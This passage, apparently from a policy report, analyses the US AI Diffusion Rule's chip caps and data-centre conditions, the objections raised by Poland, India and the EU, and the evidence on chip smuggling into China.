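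Because 13,200 GB300s have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s, a country that bought the newer chips would have had fewer chips but no less computing power. Companies in countries without a limit, however, could have replaced each H100 with a chip nearly four times as fast and kept the same number of chips. A fixed allocation would therefore have represented a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Rhodium Group warned that caps and ratios of this kind risked becoming obsolete.

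The limits for universal validated end users rose with a company's total TPP, so they did not have this weakness. If a company replaced all its H100s with GB300s, it could place more TPP in each country. The limit for national validated end users also rose, at least until 2027. Buyers under the country allocation had neither protection, so they would have been the most disadvantaged over time.

### What an approved data centre had to accept

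BIS had no direct authority over how a data centre in Riyadh or Jakarta hired its guards or chose its network equipment, but it could deny the data centre chips. Rhodium Group observed that BIS gained considerable leverage over data-centre operators by requiring a licence everywhere and then offering exemptions. The conditions BIS attached to validated end-user status went well beyond keeping the chips secure, and most applied to both national and universal validated end users.

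**Ownership.** BIS would check whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country could influence the company. It borrowed the test from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information, and added checks on the company's finances, its record on technology transfer and any concerns about its managers and owners. The company had to report shareholdings and loans from those countries. Shareholdings below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt, but only if the company's shares traded mainly on a first-tier stock exchange. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries also had to be free of ties, including joint research, to foreign military and intelligence bodies that the export regulations restrict.

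As a condition of its status, a validated end user had to follow the US Treasury's restrictions on investment in China as though it were American, and so did its parents and subsidiaries. Those rules restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. As written, the condition would have required a Gulf investment fund that owned a validated data-centre company to give up certain investments in China.

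**Chinese equipment.** The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced network equipment from suppliers based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It also had to remove its dependence on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, lists as security risks. BIS left the scope somewhat unclear. The condition refers to the company's whole supply chain, but the application form requires a plan to keep such equipment out of the data centre. Applying the condition to the whole supply chain would have been far more expensive for a telecoms operator with Chinese equipment throughout its network. Harithas noted that many second-tier countries had bought Chinese network equipment because it was cheaper, and that replacing it would be complex and costly.

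**Physical and digital security.** Data centres had to meet the security requirements for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited assessor had to certify this every year. The areas that housed the core servers could not have windows, and there had to be either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company needed ways to detect tampering with the chips and procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing them. It also had to agree on secure transport with the chip supplier, report thefts within 30 days and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.

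The strictest measures protected the weights of models above the rule's threshold. The company had to store these weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a thief could copy the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict it to a narrow interface, such as one that only accepts questions and returns answers. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the restriction would have applied at speeds above about 63 kilobytes per second, roughly that of early home broadband, and so to almost any useful connection. Even with these safeguards, an Indian company with national status could not have stored such weights in its own data centre in India, because BIS reserved that for first-tier companies.

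**Staff.** Anyone who could enter the data centre without an escort had to pass a background check. The company had to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, or for organisations on certain US sanctions and export-control lists. Former employees of ordinary Chinese companies needed extra checks. In a country such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies were major tenants of data centres, these rules could have affected many experienced engineers.

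Applicants for national validated end user status had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it. After approval, they had to submit an updated list of current customers twice a year. BIS did not ask universal validated end users for such lists, so a customer in Jakarta that did not want to be named to the US government would have had a reason to choose an American cloud company over an Indonesian one.

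**Chip accounting.** Every February and August, validated end users had to report the chips they had bought, installed or moved at each facility, and those they had lost, sold or retired. BIS required separate inventory reports in January and July. Companies had to keep records for five years, and BIS could inspect them on site. Applicants for national status had to show that they could prove the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested timing how long a chip's reply takes to reach a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take two milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since congestion can also cause delay.

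Without permission from BIS, a validated end user could not train a closed model above the $10^{26}$ threshold outside the first tier, or rent chips to a company based outside it for that purpose. It could fine-tune such a model with up to 25% of the operations used in the original training. It faced no new restriction on running finished models for customers anywhere.

BIS could not have relied on the chip limits alone to achieve this. By the formula given earlier, 320,000 H100s would pass the threshold in about nine days. Even a full country allocation would pass it in about two months, if one company had all the chips and could run them as a single cluster. The chip limits were meant to keep companies behind the largest training runs of the day, which were growing, whereas the ban used a fixed number of operations. For a national validated end user, the ban would have been the tighter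 constraint from the start, because even the 40,000 H100s allowed in early 2025 would have reached the threshold in under three months.

**Human rights.** Applicants needed either a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. They had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, abusive collection of genetic data or other repression. These terms were demanding for some of the governments most eager to buy chips, but BIS did not define the limits of lawful surveillance. A cloud company often cannot see what its customers do with rented chips, so it would have struggled to guarantee compliance.

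If a company broke any of the conditions, BIS could withdraw its status in one country or worldwide, refuse it further chips and impose other penalties under US law.

The conditions would have burdened newcomers more than the large American cloud companies, which, as Harithas pointed out, already had much of the necessary security and compliance work in place. Delay was a particular danger for newcomers, because a company that builds a data centre usually borrows heavily and counts on customers arriving soon after it opens. If it had to wait for BIS's approval, it would owe interest on an empty building with cooling and power systems designed for chips it could not yet import. Harithas expected many such companies to lease their space to first-tier cloud companies, which could install chips at once under universal status. But those tenants could not have filled every empty building, because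 each could put no more than 7% of its computing power in any one country.

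## Objections from governments placed in the second tier

Governments outside the first tier began objecting on the day BIS released the rule. Few were likely to use up their country allocation of chips before 2027. Most of the anger was about the tier BIS had put them in and what investors might conclude from it. India was the main exception, because its demand could plausibly have reached the allocation.

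### Poland and the insult to an ally

Days before Poland learned it was in the second tier, Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, had told parliament that the country would become a European leader in building "AI factories", according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI* (2025). The government had also announced plans to invest 1 billion zloty (€235 million) in AI, partly to develop a Polish language model.

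On 15 January 2025 Gawkowski called the American decision incomprehensible. He said that the United States had not informed Poland beforehand and did not understand "that it has a loyal ally". *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report from the Polish state news agency PAP, records these remarks and Poland's diplomatic response that day. The Polish embassy asked Washington to explain the classification. Gawkowski asked the foreign minister to act and said he would appeal to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology. A deputy foreign minister spoke to the US ambassador, and the American side promised consultations.

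President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland had ended up in a "second basket" of countries that the United States did not consider its most trusted friends. Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła translated his words in Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025). The strength of the Polish reaction surprised them, since Poland was a NATO ally that ranked first among American allies by the size of its arms contracts. They attributed it more to how the Biden administration had communicated the tiers than to any Polish disagreement with keeping chips from China.

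The cap itself was not an immediate problem for Poland. Dariusz Standerski, Gawkowski's deputy, said on the same day that Poland was using less than 10% of the limit and that it would not halt Polish AI development in 2025 or 2026. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) paper *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives a similar figure, with about 5,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100) installed in the country, mostly at universities and research centres.

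Sahu and Rao (2025) point out in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* that BIS did not count chips shipped before 2025, so Poland's existing 5,000 chips would not have used up any of its allocation. If all 5,000 matched an H100, Poland would have had to expand its stock from 5,000 to 55,000 to fill the allocation by the end of 2027, more than doubling it every year for three years. Three buyers using the exemption for small orders could have imported as many chips in a single year as the whole country had.

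In May, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said in an interview that the quota had been "five times more than we need", according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. He called the affair a storm in a teacup but added that "we were annoyed there were some categories and groups". Washington had just announced that it would drop the rule, so he had some reason to play the matter down, but his estimate is consistent with what Standerski had said in January, when the government was protesting loudly.

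BIS therefore had a good answer to complaints about quantity, since Poland could use the small-order exemption, double its allocation by giving assurances, or have its companies apply for national validated status. It had much less to offer on status. BIS could have said that the second tier was the default for most of the world and implied no finding against Poland, but giving assurances would only have raised Poland's cap, without moving it to a higher tier. Officials apparently did not explain the choice in private either. Standerski told reporters in March that the outgoing administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason", according to the Reuters journalist Barbara Erling.

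Other countries had similar grounds for complaint. PISM considered the exclusion of Israel, Switzerland and many EU members questionable under the official criteria. Israel, Switzerland and Singapore, like Poland, had not been subject to the 2023 licence requirement, so second-tier status reduced their access. Saudi Arabia had needed a licence since 2023, so its position worsened less. The published remedy for Israel and Switzerland was the same as for Poland.

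### India and the ceiling on growth

Indian officials reacted quietly. Unnamed government sources said on 16 January that several ministries were "evaluating the impact" of the rule, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025).

The default allocation was the same for every second-tier country, so India had more reason than Poland to worry about it. It came to roughly one H100 for every 27 people in Estonia, one for every 750 in Poland and one for every 29,000 in India.

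The best evidence of Indian demand comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme that gives researchers and start-ups access to computing power. The government had allocated 103 billion rupees to it over five years, according to its Press Information Bureau. The mission originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs. At the end of January the minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that it had lined up 18,693, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, according to CIOTechOutlook's *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power* (2025). The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) reported that the total had passed 34,000 by 30 May.

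| IndiaAI Mission | GPUs | Share of the allocation if each matched an H100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original plan | 10,000 | 20% |
| End of January 2025 | 18,693 | 37% |
| 30 May 2025 | 34,000 | 68% |

These shares are rough. The H100s and H200s in the January total have the same TPP per chip and would together have used about 29% of the allocation. The remaining 4,300 or so chips were of other kinds. Any chips already in India before 2025 would not have counted. Even so, the programme had more than tripled in size before the end of May, and private companies importing under ordinary licences would have drawn on the same allocation.

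*The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarises a discussion among Indian and American officials, companies and lawyers, held on 10 April by Carnegie India, a research centre in New Delhi. An executive from an American chip company predicted that India would soon exceed the cap, because buyers wanted the next generation of chips and the allocation would cover only about 17,000 of them. The executive had an interest in selling chips, but the figure is plausible, since it lies between the numbers of Nvidia B200s and GB300s that the allocation would cover.

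The executive also expected trouble from the 7% limit on universal validated end users, which was separate from India's allocation. The limit mattered most for American cloud companies that wanted to expand their already large operations in India.

The participants generally accepted the rule's aims of stopping chip smuggling and keeping companies from moving AI training infrastructure to adversary countries. They wanted BIS to base each country's cap on its population, AI use and friendliness to the United States. Such a formula would have helped India far more than the Baltic states, whose complaint had little to do with the number of chips.

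BIS would have answered India by pointing to national validated status, under which one approved Indian company could have installed 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. Sahu and Rao, of the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, compared this with Colossus, the cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Colossus then had 100,000 H100s, and they described it as the largest publicly known AI cluster in the world. After the rule's withdrawal, the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* concluded that Indian companies had ways to get all the chips they needed even under the rule.

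That conclusion depends on BIS approving the companies. Sahu and Rao themselves thought it implausible that BIS would approve any Indian company before the two governments had agreed on assurances. They also expected the American security standards to strain smaller data-centre operators, and the condition on Chinese equipment to complicate partnerships in other Indian industries. If BIS had approved companies, the allocation would have mattered mainly to those that did not qualify, but without approvals India could well have filled it in 2026 or 2027.

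India could already negotiate through TRUST, a technology partnership that Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Donald Trump had launched on 13 February. The two leaders had also promised a plan for building more American AI infrastructure in India. It is unclear whether Indian officials used TRUST to ask for a better tier. Asaduddin Owaisi, a member of parliament, later asked the government whether it had sought reclassification or an exemption. The July reply, the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025), gives the dates on which the United States issued and cancelled the rule and describes India's AI strategy, but does not answer his question.

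### The European Union's divided market

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded on 13 January. Virkkunen and the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they argued that unlimited sales to the EU would serve American economic and security interests. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

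The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania put the objection more precisely. They warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of damage to their national AI industries, in Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint in a question to the Commission. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for the debate on 11 February, lists the 17 EU countries outside the first tier, from Portugal and Luxembourg to Greece and Bulgaria. (The list includes Cyprus, which was in the third tier.)

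The Commission had good reason to mention companies as well as countries. In the single market, an Estonian company can normally set up in Finland on the same terms as a Finnish one. Under the headquarters test, only the Finnish company could have bought H100s in bulk for a data centre in Helsinki without a licence. The Estonian company would have been at a disadvantage throughout the EU, however few chips Estonia imported. The Commission was objecting to a difference in status that would have had practical effects from the first day of compliance.

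*European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science|Business, 2025) also reported fears for the EU's plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. The immediate danger was probably small. A researcher in Lisbon could still have used a supercomputer in Finland over the internet, as long as nobody trained a model above the rule's threshold for a company from outside the first tier. Larger supercomputers would have been harder to build in second-tier countries, because their chips would have counted against the host country's allocation unless the owner had validated status.

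BIS could have defended the division by arguing that member states differ in how well they enforce export controls. Most goods with military uses move freely within the EU, so the United States needed some check on chips moving from a country whose authorities it trusted to one whose authorities it did not. This argument is reasonable, but American officials do not seem to have presented it to the Commission. On 19 February, a Commission representative told members of the European Parliament, "The United States has simply not given us an explanation for their choice" (Agence Europe, *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy for responding to Donald Trump’s*).

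The exemptions would not have restored equal treatment either. A large French or German cloud company could have built in Poland or Portugal under universal validated status, which Polish and Portuguese companies could not have applied for. Assurances could have made treatment more uneven, because each government would have negotiated its own increase.

The Commission tried to keep the member states together. Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025) reported in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* that it collected their written comments for a single response to BIS and asked them to report any talks they held with Washington. The countries shared a complaint, but their interests did not fully align. Gawkowski had demanded in January that the United States treat all EU members alike. When a reporter asked Standerski in March whether Poland might reach the first tier, he said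 there was "a big chance". Promoting Poland alone would have removed the insult to Poland but left the single market divided.

### Planning around a decision made in Washington

A cap can deter investors long before a country reaches it. Suppose a company wanted to build a data centre and enlarge it over ten years. It might have chosen Berlin over Warsaw even if Poland had most of its allocation left, because Germany would have had no cap and nobody knew how large Poland's would be after 2027.

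Standerski's main worry was uncertainty. He said the limits ran only to 2027 and a new administration might arrange the world quite differently, which made public procurement and long-term planning difficult across Europe. He blamed the uncertainty on "arbitrary" American decisions that often had little to do with established trade rules, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025). In February he told a parliamentary committee that the decision could also affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Polish Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025).

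Ashok Chandak, the president of an Indian semiconductor industry association, expected little effect on India in the short term but thought that uncertainty over licences and trade negotiations could hold back large projects.

Large public buyers would have had difficulty with procurement. Sahu and Rao write that BIS would have granted licences on a first-come, first-served basis. Each application needed a purchase order, so a ministry that spent a year on a tender might have found that private companies had already used up the allocation. Tenders small enough for the exemption would have avoided this problem.

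BIS could have replied that published limits and running totals made access more predictable. This might have been an improvement for a buyer in the UAE, where some licences had taken months, but a Polish buyer had not needed a licence at all. BIS also gave no figures for the years after 2027 and no deadline for deciding on national status, the two things an investor in Warsaw or Mumbai most needed to know.

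Some critics objected to the dependence itself. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw and former head of a state-funded AI research centre, wrote that second-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". PISM thought that 50,000 advanced GPUs would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but would not let private companies build leading ones in the long run. Second-tier countries might then have to import the most advanced models as well as the chips.

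Sahu and Rao expected India's dependence on the United States to grow even if India got every chip it wanted. Companies with national status would build their data centres and software around American products, which would make it expensive to move later to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. American officials could also tighten the limits if they thought India was enforcing the conditions badly. Sahu and Rao advised the government to seek assurances and approvals in the short term, and in the long term to explore hardware based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design.

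A larger allocation would not have resolved this objection to dependence on the United States. The Biden administration regarded that dependence as a benefit, and had said openly that it wanted American technology to underpin the use of AI around the world. It could fairly have added that anyone who bought Nvidia chips already relied on the United States. First-tier countries also relied on it, and they had no guarantee of staying in that tier.

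### Pressure on the new administration

After President Biden left office, governments turned to his successor. The Commission had said on the first day that it looked forward to working with the next administration. Its talks then stalled for a time because American officials were waiting for their government to settle its AI policy.

Poland seems to have had better access. Gawkowski raised the restrictions with Vice-President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris in February, and Sikorski discussed them with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Standerski described the dialogue with the new administration as "very constructive". Poland also had public support from allies in Washington, where *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argued that the tiers did not account for how closely Poland and the Baltic states followed American strategic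 and economic aims.

During Poland's presidential election campaign, Karol Nawrocki, the candidate backed by the main opposition party, visited the United States in May and met Trump. He later wrote that he had urged senior White House officials and congressional leaders to reverse the rule, according to a sympathetic opinion article in The Washington Times (2025). When the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would drop the rule, Nawrocki claimed some of the credit, while Gawkowski credited months of work by the government.

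Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025) says that the broadcaster's Washington correspondent, Marek Wałkuski, rejected Nawrocki's claim. He pointed out that Reuters had reported in April, before the visit, that Trump saw chip policy as a bargaining tool in trade negotiations. The timing weakens Nawrocki's claim, but it does not show how much the government's lobbying achieved.

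The foreign complaints supplied part of the official justification. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". A Commission spokesperson repeated the phrase approvingly, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*.

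## Would the caps have kept chips from China without losing markets?

American companies and think tanks argued mainly about whether the rule would achieve its two aims of keeping advanced chips out of China and keeping the largest AI clusters in the United States and closely allied countries. Rhodium Group inferred a third aim, to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative.

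Critics replied that the caps would cost American companies sales, burden them with paperwork and send their customers to Chinese suppliers. BIS never applied the rule, so nobody can measure its effects. But many of the claims on both sides were about the chip market at the time, and there is evidence on those.

### How many chips reached China

Ken Glueck, then an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote for the company in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that worries about diversion were unfounded because companies tightly controlled the supply of chips. Two groups of researchers have since estimated how many chips smugglers moved into China.

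In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) give a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. They drew on press investigations and their own search of Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. For each of two smuggling routes, they estimated quantities such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year, then combined the results, weighting each route by how likely it was. If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, though they thought anything from 1% to 40% was possible.

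Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also covers 2025, estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. This figure is a weighted blend of two estimates. For the first, Epoch AI started with publicly alleged cases, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate, based on sales by resellers inside China, had a median of about 700,000.

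| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000–1.29 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between the two groups is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS work, and both rely on some of the same press reports. Epoch AI's other estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known. Its median guess for that share was about 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considered rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

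Even so, the evidence is strong enough to reject Glueck's general claim. The alleged cases are large, and although courts have not yet tested most of them, many would have to prove false before the problem became negligible. His narrower claim, that nobody could secretly divert large numbers of chips from American cloud providers, has held up better. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that was sending them on to China. The other rests on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Its data centres in Malaysia appeared to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

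Most known routes ran through East and Southeast Asia. In January 2025 Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist also note that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than the region's small AI industry seemed to need. The revenue share is weaker evidence, since revenue by country can follow a customer's billing address instead of where the goods are delivered.

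### Whether the rule would have stopped them

The rule would have made the most difference to Singapore and Malaysia, which the 2023 licence requirement had not covered. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, described the export quotas as an attempt to close this loophole, through which chips could reach China via third countries.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*), Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, explained that the rule used computing power as leverage over how AI spread around the world. Because chips are easy to move, he thought the United States needed a continuing relationship with whoever operated them, as he explained on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out. In support, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to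 RAND, said on the same programme that Nvidia had reportedly inspected some data centres once, after which the owners shipped the chips away. The rule would have required validated end users to account for their chips twice a year.

The largest alleged cases would have been hard to repeat under these conditions. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Even if each counted as only one H100, that was more than two and a half times a country's allocation. A company buying that many would have needed national validated status, which required passing ownership checks and opening its data centres to BIS. The Supermicro servers were equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, also more than any single second-tier country could have imported without a validated buyer.

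Smaller shipments would have been harder to stop. A buyer could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the resellers in the two studies mostly dealt in hundreds or thousands of chips. Grunewald and Fist mention reports of shipments through Japan, which was in the first tier and had no cap. The rule also did not restrict most remote use. Epoch AI's totals exclude rented chips, such as the 15,000 B200s that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent arranged to use through a Japanese cloud provider.

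BIS would also have had to enforce the rule with very few people. Grunewald and Fist found that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that BIS's enforcement budget in 2024 was $55 million. They estimated that smugglers had made more than that from three reported cases. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association and other critics considered the tiers unenforceable.

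This shortage of staff is one of the better arguments for a cap. BIS has to send someone to a data centre or trust an assessor to enforce a security standard, but it can enforce a cap mostly by adding up licences and issuing no more once the limit is reached. The handful of large American sellers will usually obey. Harithas similarly described the cap's purpose as leaving less surplus computing power in the world that could reach China.

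On the other hand, the documented cases support licensing and chip accounting more strongly than they support any particular cap. Knowing who owned Megaspeed and where its chips were would have given BIS the information it needed, whether the limit for Malaysia was 50,000 H100s or 500,000. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed roughly this approach in a February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, which asked the new administration to keep the rule's security standards and restrictions on use but drop the caps.

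No one knows how much smuggling the rule would have prevented. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned BIS in April that a delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled that year. But this does not prove that dropping the rule caused the increase. The United States also restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, from April to July, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

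### Keeping the largest clusters at home

The rule was more likely to achieve its second aim, partly because the first tier already had more than three-quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity. Heim assumed that officials had checked such figures before they chose the 75% and 50% minimums for American cloud companies. Microsoft said that more than half of its $80 billion of spending on AI infrastructure that year would be in the United States, and that a solid majority of its computing power would stay there.

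Anthropic, which supported the caps, said that the American share of semiconductor manufacturing had fallen from about 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that Chinese companies had come to dominate solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, both originally American technologies. Goodrich, another supporter, feared that AI could move abroad too, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE had over a trillion dollars to spend and were courting American companies. The comparison is imperfect because chip factories moved to countries that learned to make chips, whereas a data centre in Riyadh would still have needed to buy its chips from American companies.

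Only a few countries showed signs of a shift. Harithas, using projections from SemiAnalysis, expected Malaysia's data centre capacity to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. For comparison, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk that Meta had about 3,000 megawatts worldwide at the start of 2024. India planned about as much as Malaysia, and a Brazilian company had proposed a campus of 4,750 megawatts. Four second-tier countries each had plans for more than 1,000 megawatts, as did nine of the 18 partners.

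The caps would have mattered for those four countries. Very large clusters are also much harder to hide than a few crates of servers. Glueck made this point when he joked that the biggest data centres "draw so much power you can see them from Mars". He wanted BIS to find out who ran and used these sites, and to regulate only those. His proposal would have served the second aim with far less burden on ordinary cloud services, since BIS could have controlled a 100,000-chip cluster in Malaysia without limiting what a Polish bank could buy. It would have done much less to prevent diversion, because smugglers can gather chips from many small sites.

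Goodrich thought the caps left second-tier countries plenty of room. The fastest supercomputer in the United States, which the government uses to model nuclear weapons, had 44,000 processors, and an allocation of 50,000 H100s would have let any country build one that size. This argument is fair for scientific computing but less convincing for commercial AI, where companies were already building clusters of 100,000 chips.

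If BIS had enforced the caps, some of the blocked data centres would have moved to first-tier countries. Harithas expected Australia to gain most, because it had abundant energy and operators with experience building for the large cloud companies. But Patel doubted that all the blocked projects could move, since Western countries were already short of data centres. The rule might therefore have kept the largest clusters in friendly countries partly by preventing others from being built anywhere.

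### Lost sales and paperwork

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls would not stifle innovation or American technological leadership, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. But Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" in a company statement and said it would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. Trade groups for chipmakers and for the makers of chipmaking tools had complained to President Biden in a letter, Virtualization Review (2025) reported.

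Some of the companies' claims were wrong or exaggerated. Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers, but Heim explained that for second-tier countries it covered only data-centre chips. Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%, without showing how he calculated this. That figure is very hard to reconcile with the first tier's share of capacity. If sales had followed existing capacity, even a complete ban on sales to the second tier would have closed off less than a quarter of the market, and the rule was far from a complete ban.

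A more careful estimate would need Nvidia's sales to second-tier countries, for which there is no good public figure. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, and 17% of its revenue came from China, so at least a third came from all other foreign countries, in both tiers. Goodrich said that only the suppliers of chips and servers knew how many chips went to the second tier.

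Even with those figures, Nvidia would have lost little if American cloud companies had bought the chips it could not sell there. Patel thought they would have bought only some of them, because they lacked the buildings and power to install the rest, and because competition from foreign buyers had helped to keep demand high. He expected Nvidia to lose money and the companies with universal validated status to benefit "massively". His reasoning is sound, but he did not estimate the size of the loss.

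Goodrich suggested watching what companies told their shareholders, because some had publicly called earlier export controls catastrophic and later told investors the controls would have no effect. Heim wondered whether the companies were protesting so loudly because a new president might listen. When the two spoke, neither had seen a company warn its shareholders about the rule.

The paperwork was a burden. Glueck pointed out that thousands of commercial data centres did not meet the government's security standard for sensitive data and had no other reason to meet it. The draft he was writing about gave companies 60 days to comply. BIS extended this to 120 days but kept the standard. As Goodrich replied, the largest cloud companies already had the certification, which may help explain why Microsoft was content to keep the standards that Oracle attacked. Without the caps, Microsoft could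 have expanded freely while smaller competitors struggled to qualify.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the whole rule and asked BIS to strengthen it. The company sold no chips and competed with Chinese developers, so its position also suited its business.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS that American developers need people worldwide to use their models because the developers learn from the resulting data. This was a weaker objection to the caps, since foreign customers could still have used American models over the internet.

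### Whether buyers would have turned to China

The most serious charge against the caps was that they would help Chinese chipmakers. In *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, Brad Smith (2025) compared AI with telecoms. Western companies had led the market for network equipment until Huawei, with government subsidies, sold its products across the developing world. By 2020 the United States was trying to get Huawei's equipment out of other countries' networks. Smith said that China was beginning to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips, and that customers in second-tier countries now worried about their supply of American chips. Semafor (2025) reported that he had warned in February that Beijing was using the rule to argue that countries could not rely on the United States.

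In 2025, however, China did not have the chips to replace Nvidia abroad. Harithas cites a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of that year, while American companies would install 14.3 million faster chips in the United States alone. The US Commerce Department gave Congress a much lower figure for Huawei: about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Part of the difference may come from silicon that Huawei already had. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC in Taiwan had made enough of it for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs.

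Either figure left little to export. Goodrich said that nobody had found a data centre outside China that ran on Chinese chips and had the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s. The smuggling estimates also suggest that Huawei could not supply enough good chips, because Chinese companies would hardly have gone to such trouble to get Nvidia's if it could.

Software was another obstacle to switching to Huawei. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Goodrich doubted that a cloud company in, say, Thailand had engineers who could rebuild everything for Huawei's equivalent. He expected buyers who disliked the licensing process to choose Nvidia's H20, which did not count towards the caps. Telecoms operators had no such option, so Smith's comparison does not easily apply to the short term.

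It may fit the longer term better. By October 2025 some leading Chinese models were running on chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon, and developers had begun to train a few on Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). This progress was inside China and doesn't show that China was exporting chips. Production figures from 2025 are a poor guide to what Chinese companies could sell by the end of 2026. Goodrich also said China could export chips before it had a surplus if its own companies used more H20s, which would free a small number of Chinese chips for prominent projects abroad.

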